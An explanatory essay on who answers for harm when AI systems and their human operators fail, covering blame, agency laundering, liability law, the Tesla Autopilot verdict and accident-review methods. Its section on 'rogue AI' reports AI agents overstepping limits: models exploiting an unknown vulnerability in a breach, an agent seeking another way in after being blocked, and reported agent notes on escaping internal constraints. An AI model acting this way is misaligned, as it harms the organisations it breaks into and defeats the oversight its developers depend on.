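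"Many hands" can be an excuse too, because when everyone contributed, each person can point to the others. Naming the engineer at least gets an inquiry started, and she may be the only person who can describe what the approval screen showed. Cooper and colleagues suggest that, in principle, most or all of the many hands could be accountable, so an inquiry could name the engineer and then go on to her managers and the AI company. The damage comes from ending the inquiry with the engineer, and not every investigator who finds an operator's error stops there.

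Blaming a person can also protect the product and the people who chose it. A company can even arrange for an employee to be involved, and a finding of human error may then conceal the company's part. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham call this kind of concealment agency laundering. Their example is a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do so. To avoid her colleagues' anger, she gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows will abolish it. When colleagues complain, she says it was the committee's decision.

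In their definition, a person or organisation launders its agency if it meets five conditions. The retailer's managers would meet all of them in the following version of the example:

1. They are morally responsible for some area of activity. The managers are responsible for the agent's access to company data.
2. They make sure that something or someone else is also a cause of what happens there. The managers require the engineer's approval for each command.
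3. They credit this go-between with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability. The managers describe her approvals as dependable human oversight.
4. In this way they obscure how far they caused the outcome themselves. After the deletion, everyone looks at her click.
5. As a result, they fail to account properly for what happened. The managers never explain why the agent had access to live data.

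In the technological examples Rubel and colleagues discuss, the go-between is software. They consider Facebook a clear case because of how it responded to complaints that its automated system let advertisers target racist audiences. But under their definition, the go-between can also be a person. Elish's moral crumple zone describes what happens to the operator, whereas agency laundering describes what the people behind the operator did wrong.

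The concept can't be used to establish who was responsible, though, because applying the first condition requires already knowing. If the engineer was at fault and her managers had taken every sensible precaution, they would also point to her approval, and they would be right. The fifth condition is easier to check from outside. A retailer that blames the engineer but also publishes who set up her login, and why, has accounted for its own part. Blaming users also doesn't always protect a product, since customers may wonder why it is so easy to misuse.

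Calling a failure human error may also lead to the wrong fix, because correcting a person leaves the latent conditions in place. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* argues that blaming people who approve AI decisions under time pressure may be unfair and may not lead to "appropriate structural remedies".

Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a case at a large US retailer, as told by an executive whose company sells employee-monitoring software. An employee had used AI to automate customer emails, but the instructions contained a mistake. In less than six hours, the bot wrongly told over 18,000 customers that they were getting a refund or that their order was cancelled. The retailer could limit the damage from such mistakes, whoever makes them, by requiring the bot to pause after its first hundred emails until someone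 has read a few. Teaching employees to write better instructions would not be enough, because somebody would eventually write another bad one.

A company that attributes an accident to "user error" can still improve its processes, as Amazon did when it introduced peer review. But if other companies that use the same tool read only that a user made a mistake, they may just tell their own staff to be careful and miss the more useful fix.

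People who expect blame may keep quiet about their mistakes. An organisation can't fix a hazard it hasn't heard about, so punishing people for errors could lead to more accidents. An early warning could have helped in the case of the Therac-25, whose known overdoses occurred between June 1985 and January 1987 (*An Investigation of Therac 25 Accidents*, 1993). *Therac-25*, a teaching case in computer ethics, notes that unreported accidents contribute to later ones, or at least do nothing to prevent them.

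That supports the claim about missing reports, but it doesn't show that fear of blame caused them. An organisation can promise not to punish people who report honest mistakes and still record exactly what they did. That would name the human error without giving anyone much reason to hide the next one. It wouldn't stop an organisation's leaders from staying silent, though, and in the Australian case the company itself waited a month to report.

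### Does "rogue AI" excuse the company?

Many critics object to the word "rogue" in particular. Bernard Montel, an executive at Tenable, which sells security products, argued in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026) that the word gives developers and deployers "a convenient scapegoat". He thinks it distracts companies from basic controls, such as strict permissions, and regulators from legal liability. He has a commercial interest in that argument, but permissions did matter in several of the incidents.

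Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, writes that frightening stories can be good publicity because they make a company's models sound powerful. Higgins cites an OpenAI engineering lead who told a security conference that the Hugging Face breach was a "watershed moment for computer security". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* rejects the idea that the breach was a marketing stunt, because OpenAI lost control of its models and law enforcement got involved. It concedes that a company might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' abilities, but doubts that the benefit would outweigh the harm of having a model it can't control.

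TechRadar also claims that companies themselves often called their escaped models "rogue", though OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face did not. A company can also blame a machine in plain language. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that its engineers have shown to be 94% accurate. When it misses a tumour, the engineers can say it is performing as expected. This treats the 6% error rate as a natural property of the machine, even though people decided that 94% accuracy was good enough to use it on patients.

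Platformer answers the critics that AI companies are responsible for what their models do but do not fully control them. Its author, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, accepts that attributing intentions to models could absolve the people who built them. But he thinks critics use this point to avoid discussing what the models did. At Hugging Face, the models found and exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. Reuters also reported, citing three unnamed people, that an OpenAI agent had left notes on how agents could free themselves from the company's internal constraints, but it could not establish whether the notes were connected to the breach.

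Higgins, by contrast, denies that the agents were "hacking" and argues that either OpenAI permitted the access or its restrictions were inadequate. The restrictions were plainly inadequate, but that doesn't explain why the models looked for a way around them when another model might have given up. A hospital deciding whether to use such a model needs to know how the model behaves when something blocks its way, and an account that mentions only the missing safeguards would leave that out.

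Nissenbaum's comparison with a bullet is sound as a claim about blame, which is how she used it, but it is a poor guide to prevention. Unlike a bullet, the agent in the Australian case looked for another way in after it was blocked, and developers can train a model to stop when a site refuses it access.

Higgins's stronger point is that OpenAI's agreement with METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, did not cover how effective the company's safeguards were. The public therefore has an outside account of what the models did but not of what OpenAI failed to do, so even a careful reader could focus too much on the models.

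Taking the models' behaviour seriously is compatible with holding a company accountable. The Journal's *This week's snazzy AI event in the RDS* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants companies to "assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start". A company that knows its model may ignore limits has more reason to restrict and monitor it, and a weaker excuse if the company fails to do so.

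### Which human?

Much of the dispute arises because "human" can refer to different people. Those who insist on human responsibility are often thinking of the company that built or deployed the AI, while those who distrust findings of human error are usually thinking of the operator. Elish and the columnist in The Irish Times could agree about almost every case, because she objects to blaming a pilot for a badly designed cockpit and he objects to blaming the AI for OpenAI's decisions. He writes that the responsible people may be frontline staff, founders or both. The Irish Times' June column *We have to manage the AI revolution* (2026) is more specific and calls for accountability from programmers, the managers of companies that sell AI and the decision-makers in institutions that use it, but doesn't mention operators.

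Business leaders don't agree on this either. A Wharton survey reported by Entrepreneur asked more than 1,000 of them who should answer for a serious mistake by an AI system. About a quarter chose the employee using it, another quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. Around 10% chose the AI vendor, and about as many were unsure. These leaders could all accept that the retailer's deletion was "human error" and still disagree about who should answer to its customers.

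Those people could answer different questions:

| Who answers | What they can explain | What they can change | What remains unexplained if the inquiry stops there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer (operator) | What she saw and why she approved it | Her own approvals | Why the agent could reach live data |
| Her manager | Why one approval was enough | Review rules and workloads, perhaps permissions | Why the company introduced the agent on those terms |
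| The retailer (deployer) | Its policies and choice of tool | Access, staffing and compensation for customers | Why the agent proposed the deletion |
| The AI company (developer) | How it trained the agent and designed the approval screen | The model and the screen | How the retailer set up and supervised it |

Blame can shift from one of these people to another without anyone noticing. *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), from the conservative outlet Townhall, summarises an analysis of the Hugging Face breach by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Townhall attributes the decisive failures to the "human engineers" who disabled safeguards and let the test continue, although leaving the safeguards off was OpenAI's deliberate choice. Townhall corrects the story of a rogue AI but puts most of the blame on employees who may have been carrying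 out a plan that others approved. It also asks why "the people in charge" allowed it.

### Answering for harm one could not prevent

Identifying the human behind an error doesn't end the disagreement. In the Air France case, a bereaved father wanted executives sent to prison even though the court had convicted both companies. A company can explain itself and pay, but its managers may treat a modest fine as a business expense. Naming individuals gives them a personal reason to act, but some may have been unable to prevent the harm.

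One view is that a person's role is enough to make them accountable. Cooper and colleagues note that people can be accountable for a harm without being directly responsible for it, because of their position, their ability to explain what happened or their money. Rubel and colleagues discuss Hart's example of a captain who gets drunk and wrecks a ship. A court convicts the captain of negligence, and the employer has to pay for the losses. The employer may have had no way to keep the captain sober that night, but few people would find it outrageous that the employer has to pay.

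Holding a role responsible can also create an incentive. If executives know they will have to answer for any serious failure, they can't protect themselves by staying ignorant, so they have a reason to ask about permissions and staffing beforehand. They chose a job with authority and high pay, so it seems fair that they risk losing it over such a failure.

The objection is that blame requires control. If two executives take identical precautions and only one has an accident, it would be strange to call that one a worse person or send them to prison for bad luck.

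Both views can be right if "answering" means different things. Accepting a role can create a duty to explain what happened, and an organisation can reasonably agree to pay for harm it couldn't have prevented. An executive can lose their job after a disaster without deserving moral blame, because the job was never guaranteed. Criminal punishment is much harder to justify without fault. The June column in The Irish Times proposes that owners, managers and officials face civil and criminal penalties for damage caused by AI, but it doesn't specify whether they would have to be at fault.

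The argument from role is weakest for operators. The engineer accepted a job that included checking commands, so her colleagues can fairly ask what she checked and why she approved the deletion. But she didn't receive an executive's pay or authority in return for risking dismissal over a login she couldn't change. Her acceptance would count for more if she could have refused the task without penalty.

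Middle managers are harder to judge. Suppose the engineer's manager had asked for a second reviewer, but the directors refused and told him to introduce the agent by the end of the month. He could have resigned, or delayed and risked his job, but he went ahead. Two people who agree on every fact about the incident could still disagree about how much to blame him. Someone who thinks that accepting a role means accepting its risks will hold him partly to blame, while someone who puts more weight on control will blame the directors first.

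## Whom does the law hold liable when the operator had little control?

A court that hears a claim over the deleted database has to decide who pays, even if people still disagree about how much to blame the engineer's manager. Most such claims would rely on negligence or product liability.

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by taking less care than a reasonable person would have in their position. A court would compare the engineer to a reasonable engineer with the same screen and workload. If the reasonable engineer would also have approved the command, the actual engineer was not negligent, and the claimant has to find someone else who was careless, such as whoever gave the agent access to live data. Even if she was negligent, a customer would normally sue the retailer as her employer. Private drivers and self-employed professionals are more likely to be sued personally.

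Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, usually without proof that the manufacturer was careless. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. An approval screen that shows only a script's file name might fail either test. But a manufacturer doesn't have to make its product foolproof, and American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

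### When the user could not have known

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that negligence law fits poorly when people rely on AI to make decisions. The law requires people to guard only against risks that a reasonable person would foresee. A doctor may know that a diagnostic system is sometimes wrong without being able to tell when, and she may be using it because it finds patterns she can't see. Selbst adds that people have limited attention and react slowly, so even a reasonable user may fail to catch a visible error.

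In either situation, a court that applied the law correctly would find the user not negligent. If the developer had also taken reasonable care, the victim would get nothing from a negligence claim, which is the legal counterpart of a responsibility gap. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) similarly warns that courts may struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blameworthiness to systems that behave unpredictably.

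As with Matthias's argument, one reply is that people can be at fault for risks they know only statistically. A court could ask, for example, whether a hospital was careless to buy a system that it knew would miss some tumours. But this helps the victim only if buying the system was unreasonable. If the system misses fewer tumours than doctors do, buying it was probably sensible, and patients whose tumours it misses still have no negligence claim.

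Courts could also make the opposite mistake and hold the user liable for an error she had no real chance of catching. Tom Lawton and colleagues (2024) warn of this in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. A liability sink is a clinician who is legally liable for an AI's mistake without enough understanding of the recommendation or practical control over it. The term is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, which concerns blame more generally. Lawton and colleagues think the usual way of using AI in medicine reduces the doctor to a "sense check" on the machine while leaving her accountable for the decision.

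They describe a risk and do not count doctors who have lost such cases. Mock jurors were harsh towards radiologists who overruled a correct AI, which suggests that the risk is real. A hospital or insurer would often pay the damages, but the doctor could still face professional discipline and years of litigation.

### Four laws, four approaches

Legislators have responded in different ways, and none of the four laws below fully protects an operator.

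| Approach | Law | When it applies | What an operator still risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require human oversight | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Negligence claims and discipline under national law |
| Make the producer pay | EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | A claim by the producer for a share of the damages |
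| Give the user immunity | UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Not yet fully in force | Prosecution for failing to take over in time |
| Bar the defence that the AI acted autonomously | California's AB 316 | Since 1 January 2026 | Being named as the person at fault |

### Requiring oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

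- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. Together, the two articles address authority, information and ability, which are most of what effective control requires. Neither expressly requires that these people have enough time to make each decision, though a court could treat time as part of the necessary support.

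These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply first to systems used in listed areas, such as hiring, and later to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The retailer's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, so neither article would help the engineer.

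Even where the Act applies, it does not make the overseer immune from liability. It imposes duties on companies and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching them, but it leaves negligence and employment law to the member states. A company could use an overseer's training record as evidence that she had everything she needed to do the job. A self-employed doctor may be both the deployer and the overseer, in which case the deployer's duties also fall on her.

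Ben Green (2022) criticises rules of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and argued that they rely on people to provide oversight that, on the evidence, they mostly cannot provide. He also argued that such rules legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer concerns about an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, and that official is easy to blame if something goes wrong. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. He then wants the public to be able to review and approve the plan before the agency goes ahead.

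A defender of the EU rules can reply that Article 14 requires more than a person's presence. It mentions automation bias and requires the developer to design the system for effective oversight, and other articles set requirements for risk management, data quality and accuracy. If the overseers can't catch errors, the company should be in breach of the Act and unable to blame them.

The reply depends on how regulators check compliance. If they plant errors and see how many the overseers catch, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its experiment, they will largely meet Green's demand for evidence. If they check only for a stop button and a training certificate, the Act will do what he fears. Because of the postponement, nobody will know for some time which check regulators will use.

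### Making the producer pay

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people a claim against the producer, whatever the operator did. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the producer was careless.

The producer usually holds the evidence, so the directive also lets a court order it to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. If the producer refuses, the court must presume a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely. The producer can rebut these presumptions, and can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

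Under Article 13, a producer can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party also contributed to the damage. If a hospital's AI system is defective and a doctor carelessly accepts its advice, the producer still owes the patient full compensation, though it may be able to recover a share from the doctor or her employer under national law. If the operator is the one hurt, her own carelessness can reduce or cancel her compensation.

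The retailer couldn't use the directive to recover its lost sales, because only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to private property and loss of data they don't use professionally. The European Commission had also proposed a directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Giving the user immunity

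The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest to protect the person in the driver's seat. It creates the role of "user-in-charge" for someone who could take control of a car that is driving itself. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, that person generally commits no offence if the car drives illegally. If the car runs a red light, regulators deal with the company responsible for the self-driving system.

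The immunity ends if the car issues a "transition demand", a warning to take over within a set period, and that period runs out. The user is then legally responsible for the driving again, whether or not they have taken the wheel. Users must also stay fit to drive throughout the journey, so they can't sleep or get drunk. The immunity covers only criminal offences. Compensation falls under an Act of 2018, which makes the insurer pay victims first and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible for the accident.

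The law thus reflects Bainbridge's point that a person needs time to take over. How much it protects users will depend on whether the set period is long enough for someone who has been reading or daydreaming. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

Only cars that can drive safely without a person monitoring them qualify. The driver of a car with Tesla's Autopilot would get no immunity, because Autopilot requires constant supervision, and nor would someone in the position of the Uber safety driver who pleaded guilty to endangerment. This is logical, since these drivers have a duty to watch the road. But it excludes people who have to supervise a system that usually works, and these are the people for whom human oversight becomes difficult. Coding agents have no such authorisation scheme, and a company that asks its engineers to approve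 every command is treating them like the driver of a supervised car.

### Barring the excuse that the AI did it

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) addresses attempts to blame the AI instead of a human. In a lawsuit over harm allegedly caused by AI, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

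The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), acknowledged that no defendant was known to have succeeded with this argument. Its example of an attempt was the Canadian case Moffatt v. Air Canada. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline later refused the discount because its policy required people to apply before they flew.

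In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees to a passenger who had received wrong information from its chatbot. The tribunal described the airline as arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The case became famous for this claim, though the words in the decision are the tribunal's summary and not a quotation from the airline. The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

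Air Canada also blamed the customer, Moffatt, for not following the chatbot's link to a page with the correct policy. Meta similarly complained that its engineer should have checked an AI agent's answer. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument because Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the website was more reliable than another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so negligence law was adequate for this simple case. Negligence law would be harder to apply if the company had tested the chatbot thoroughly and the error had been almost impossible to foresee.

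AB 316 rules out the argument about a separate entity but still allows the one about the customer. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that an earlier version might prevent companies from presenting evidence about causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The final law expressly allows all three. In California, the retailer therefore can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that the engineer should have stopped the agent.

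The ban could also apply to the engineer. Because she "used" the agent, she couldn't argue in court that it had acted autonomously, though she could argue that she had no way to foresee the deletion. The law stops companies from blaming the AI's autonomy but doesn't protect employees from blame, and it may give companies a stronger reason to look for an employee's mistake.

### How a jury divided the fault

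In Benavides v. Tesla, a jury had to divide fault between a careless driver and the company that made his car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He was pressing the accelerator, which raised the speed to 62 mph and overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it, ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

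The evidence against McGee was strong, and much of it came from his own statements. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida records that he told an emergency operator he hadn't been looking. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He also knew that he, not the car, was responsible for detecting stop signs.

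But Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads, and the car let McGee use it on a two-lane county road. If a driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, the car recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot, but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the trip that ended in the crash. Tesla's records showed this misuse, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. On that trip, the car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but gave no audible warning about any of them.

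Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that the crash was "entirely the doing" of a reckless driver. It said that no car could have prevented the crash in 2019, because the driver was pressing the accelerator. It also argued that liability would discourage companies from introducing safety features that help most drivers. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that the driver might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot.

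Before the trial, the judge had rejected the idea that McGee's admissions made him the only cause. An injury can have several legal causes, and the plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent and that Tesla could have foreseen this. The appeal court in the Air France case similarly treated the pilots' reactions as part of a chain of events that began with the companies.

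In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla had to pay only its share of the compensation. The jury put Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla owed him $23.1 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported that Tesla also owed the estate $19.5 million, and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum, so he was not a defendant.

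The jury had no formula for the percentages and gave no reasons for them, so they are less precise than they look. Giving McGee the larger share was reasonable, because he had the authority, information, time and ability to prevent the crash until he looked away. His strikeouts count against both him and Tesla, because they show that he kept ignoring warnings and that Tesla had evidence of it.

The amount each party pays under a given split of fault also depends on who was hurt and where. Marquette University Law School points out that if McGee had been the injured plaintiff, he would have recovered nothing in most US states under the same split. Under the new EU directive, a court that found Autopilot defective would have ordered Tesla to pay the victims' full compensation, about $129 million by the jury's figures, and Tesla could then have sought McGee's share from him. But EU courts would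 be much less likely to add punitive damages, which made up most of the American award.

In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, so the verdict isn't final. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief in which the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. They want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation.

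In September the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot's marketing misled McGee and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla again blamed McGee's recklessness in a filing reported on 9 November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). If Tesla wins on the ground that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, manufacturers will find it easier to escape liability whenever a driver was also careless.

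### Claims over AI agents

No court appears to have decided yet how to divide liability among the operator, deployer and developer of an AI agent. The incidents of July 2026 could have produced such a case, but the victims would first have faced a practical problem because the companies whose models broke in also held the main records of what had happened, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler noted in a client alert.

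A victim that doesn't know about a break-in, as happened in Anthropic's tests, can't sue. One that does know has to show that someone was careless, and the proof may depend on the AI company's logs. AB 316 would prevent the company from arguing in a California court that its model had acted autonomously, but the victim would still have to prove the rest of its case. The EU directive's disclosure rules wouldn't help, because the victims were organisations, not individuals. Lowenstein Sandler therefore advises companies to sign contracts that require AI providers and test vendors to notify them of incidents that reach the companies' systems.

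Contracts would also matter in the retailer's case. The retailer presumably accepted the AI company's terms, which may cap what the AI company has to pay or make the customer responsible for reviewing the agent's commands. If so, the retailer would bear most of the loss even if the approval screen was badly designed. The engineer never negotiated those terms, but the retailer could cite them to explain why checking the commands was her job.

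## How can a finding of human error be tested?

A contract may make the engineer responsible for checking the agent's commands, but it can't show that she did the job badly. To show that, an investigator has to compare what she did with what her employer could reasonably expect of her. Accident investigators in aviation, medicine and software have developed several ways to make this comparison.

### Would someone else have done the same?

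The simplest way to test a finding of human error is the substitution test. The aviation tutorial *Consequences 2* credits it to Johnston, a human factors specialist and Aer Lingus training captain, who proposed it in 1995. When one person's unsafe act clearly played a part in an accident, the investigator imagines a comparable colleague from the same work area in that person's place. If the colleague would probably have done the same thing, the problem is more likely to lie in the job than in the person.

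Under a safety guide from Vietnam Airlines, peers of the person who made the error judge whether they could have made it too. If they think so, the person is probably blameless. If not, the investigator looks for reasons in the system, such as insufficient training, before considering negligence.

NHS England's *Being fair decision-making tool* (2025) is similarly cautious. Hospitals may use it only if a review of the wider system has raised concerns about an individual, and a patient safety specialist and someone from the workforce team must apply it together. If colleagues would have acted the same way, the reviewers normally return to the system unless someone still suspects the individual of recklessness, wilful neglect or malice. If colleagues would have acted differently, or the reviewers are unsure, they consider the person's experience and whether they were included when their peers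 received the relevant training. An engineer who joined the retailer a month after everyone else's training might fail the substitution test through no fault of her own.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands was in effect a large substitution test. Most testers approved the dangerous command, so many comparable engineers would probably have approved the deletion too.

Peers who know the outcome may imagine they would have been more careful. The retailer could reduce this problem by showing them the log up to the harmful approval, without saying which command did the damage. A bad habit that the whole team shares is harder to deal with. If all the retailer's engineers approve commands without reading them, each one passes the test, and the investigator still doesn't know who let the habit spread.

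### Tracing an act up the organisation

*The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) offers a way to continue the inquiry. The system, HFACS, builds on Reason's Swiss cheese model, which Shappell and Wiegmann admired but found hard to apply because it did not specify what the holes were. They drew up a list of possible holes from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and arranged it in four levels.

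| Level | What investigators look for | Possible finding at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors of skill, decision or perception, and violations of rules | The engineer approved the deletion |
| Preconditions | Fatigue, poor communication and, in a later version, equipment design | She was tired, and the screen showed only a file name |
| Unsafe supervision | Poor guidance, risky planning, known problems left alone, supervisors who break rules | Her manager decided that one approval was enough |
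| Organisational influences | Budgets, working climate and procedures | Directors wanted the agent in use by the end of the month |

HFACS deals with shared bad habits by distinguishing two kinds of violation. An exceptional violation is an isolated breach of the rules, and management doesn't condone it. A routine violation is habitual, and people in authority often tolerate it, as when police ignore drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. An investigator who finds a routine violation must therefore look for the supervisors who failed to enforce the rule.

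But the system can classify only what somebody has already found. In *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents*, Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues (2006) had pilots apply it to 1,020 US accidents from 1990 to 2002 that involved an error by aircrew or supervisors. At least two pilots coded each accident independently, and they agreed more than 85% of the time. The pilots found skill-based errors in 56.5% of the accidents, inadequate supervision in 3.5% and problems with the technological environment in 1.5%. They found no case in which a supervisor had failed to correct a known problem.

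These figures reflect what NTSB investigators chose to record, because the pilots who coded the reports had instructions not to add any cause the NTSB had not named. The low figures for managers and equipment therefore don't establish that they rarely contribute to crashes. High agreement between coders doesn't fix this, because two people can agree perfectly about an incomplete report. Shappell and colleagues also couldn't reliably separate routine from exceptional violations, because most investigations lacked the necessary detail. As a result, nobody could tell which violations should have led investigators to a supervisor.

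### Reviews without blame

EU Regulation 376/2014, which governs the reporting of safety incidents in civil aviation, relies on a "just culture" to encourage people to report their mistakes. It defines this as a culture in which organisations don't punish front-line operators or other people for acts, omissions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but don't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

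The regulation doesn't apply to online retailers, but the idea has spread beyond aviation. The NHS's *A just culture guide for information governance and cyber security* applies it to data incidents, which are much closer to the engineer's case. A just culture would protect her if nobody had taught her to recognise a destructive script, but it might not if she had knowingly skipped a mandatory second review to get home early.

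Many software companies use blameless reviews for similar reasons. The people involved reconstruct the timeline, explain what they saw and knew at each point, and agree on fixes. Amazon calls its review process Correction of Error. In its statement about Kiro, Amazon wrote that it had used the process for more than two decades and that it reviews incidents "irrespective of customer impact". Amazon didn't explain how the process works or whether it protects the people involved. The Decoder reported that Amazon had posted a postmortem of the December outage internally, but the document is not public.

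A public statement about "user error" could undermine such a review, because engineers who expect their employer to describe their next mistake that way may be less frank, even if nobody disciplines them.

Blameless reviews can also become accountability sinks by sparing managers who deserve criticism. Suppose the retailer's review concludes that "approval controls were insufficient". The engineer escapes blame, but so does the manager who decided against a second approver, even though he had more power than she did to prevent the deletion.

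An organisation can avoid punishing people and still record their decisions. The review could state that the manager turned down a second approver in March and give his reasons. Shappell and Wiegmann write that letting staff work independently "does not divorce the supervisor from accountability". The EU definition also covers "other persons", which could include a director, but a director who ignored repeated warnings could lose its protection through gross negligence.

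This reply is convincing only if the reviewers can question people senior to them. An engineer who reports to the manager will hesitate to write that the manager refused a safeguard, so a serious incident needs a reviewer from outside the manager's chain of command. That reviewer can also apply the substitution test to the manager. If any manager with the same budget and deadline would have refused the safeguard, the reviewer should talk to whoever set the budget and deadline.

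### How much did each cause matter?

An investigator who has found several causes may want to know which mattered most. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that they call the degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

A cause scores 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it. A factor that isn't a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have changed the result by switching sides, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one supporter could change the result, so k is 5 and each scores 1/6.

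The Kiro incident can serve only as a simplified example because the internal report is not public. Suppose three things were necessary for the outage: the role was broad enough to delete the environment, nobody gave a second approval, and the agent chose to delete the environment instead of making a smaller repair. According to the Financial Times, as reported in The Decoder, AWS normally requires a second person's approval, but the engineers didn't need it in this case.

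If all three factors were necessary, changing any one of them would have prevented the outage, so k is 0 for each factor and each scores 1. The calculation therefore gives no basis for calling the role the root cause. Amazon chose to call it that, and may have had a good reason to emphasise it, for example because permissions are easy to fix. The scores add up to 3, so they aren't shares of responsibility like the percentages in the Tesla verdict.

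Now suppose the engineer had two roles, either of which allowed the deletion. Removing one would have made no difference while she still had the other, so k is 1 and each role scores 1/2. The score is useful for planning repairs, because a score below 1 means that fixing that fault alone would not have been enough. It is less suitable for dividing blame, since two careless administrators would each score half as much as one acting alone. Chockler and Halpern point out that American tort law often rejects this reasoning and does not reduce a wrongdoer's responsibility when someone else also caused the injury.

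The measure can also miss real differences between causes. Suppose the agent could have deleted the database either through its own broad role, or through the engineer's login combined with a missing check. To prevent the deletion, the retailer would have had to fix the role and one of the other two faults. All three faults score 1/2, although only the role had to be fixed in every case. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the measure for ignoring this difference and proposes using the Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of fixing them. Here it gives 2/3 to the role and 1/6 to each of the others. But it wouldn't identify a root cause in the simplified Kiro case either, since each of the three necessary factors would get 1/3.

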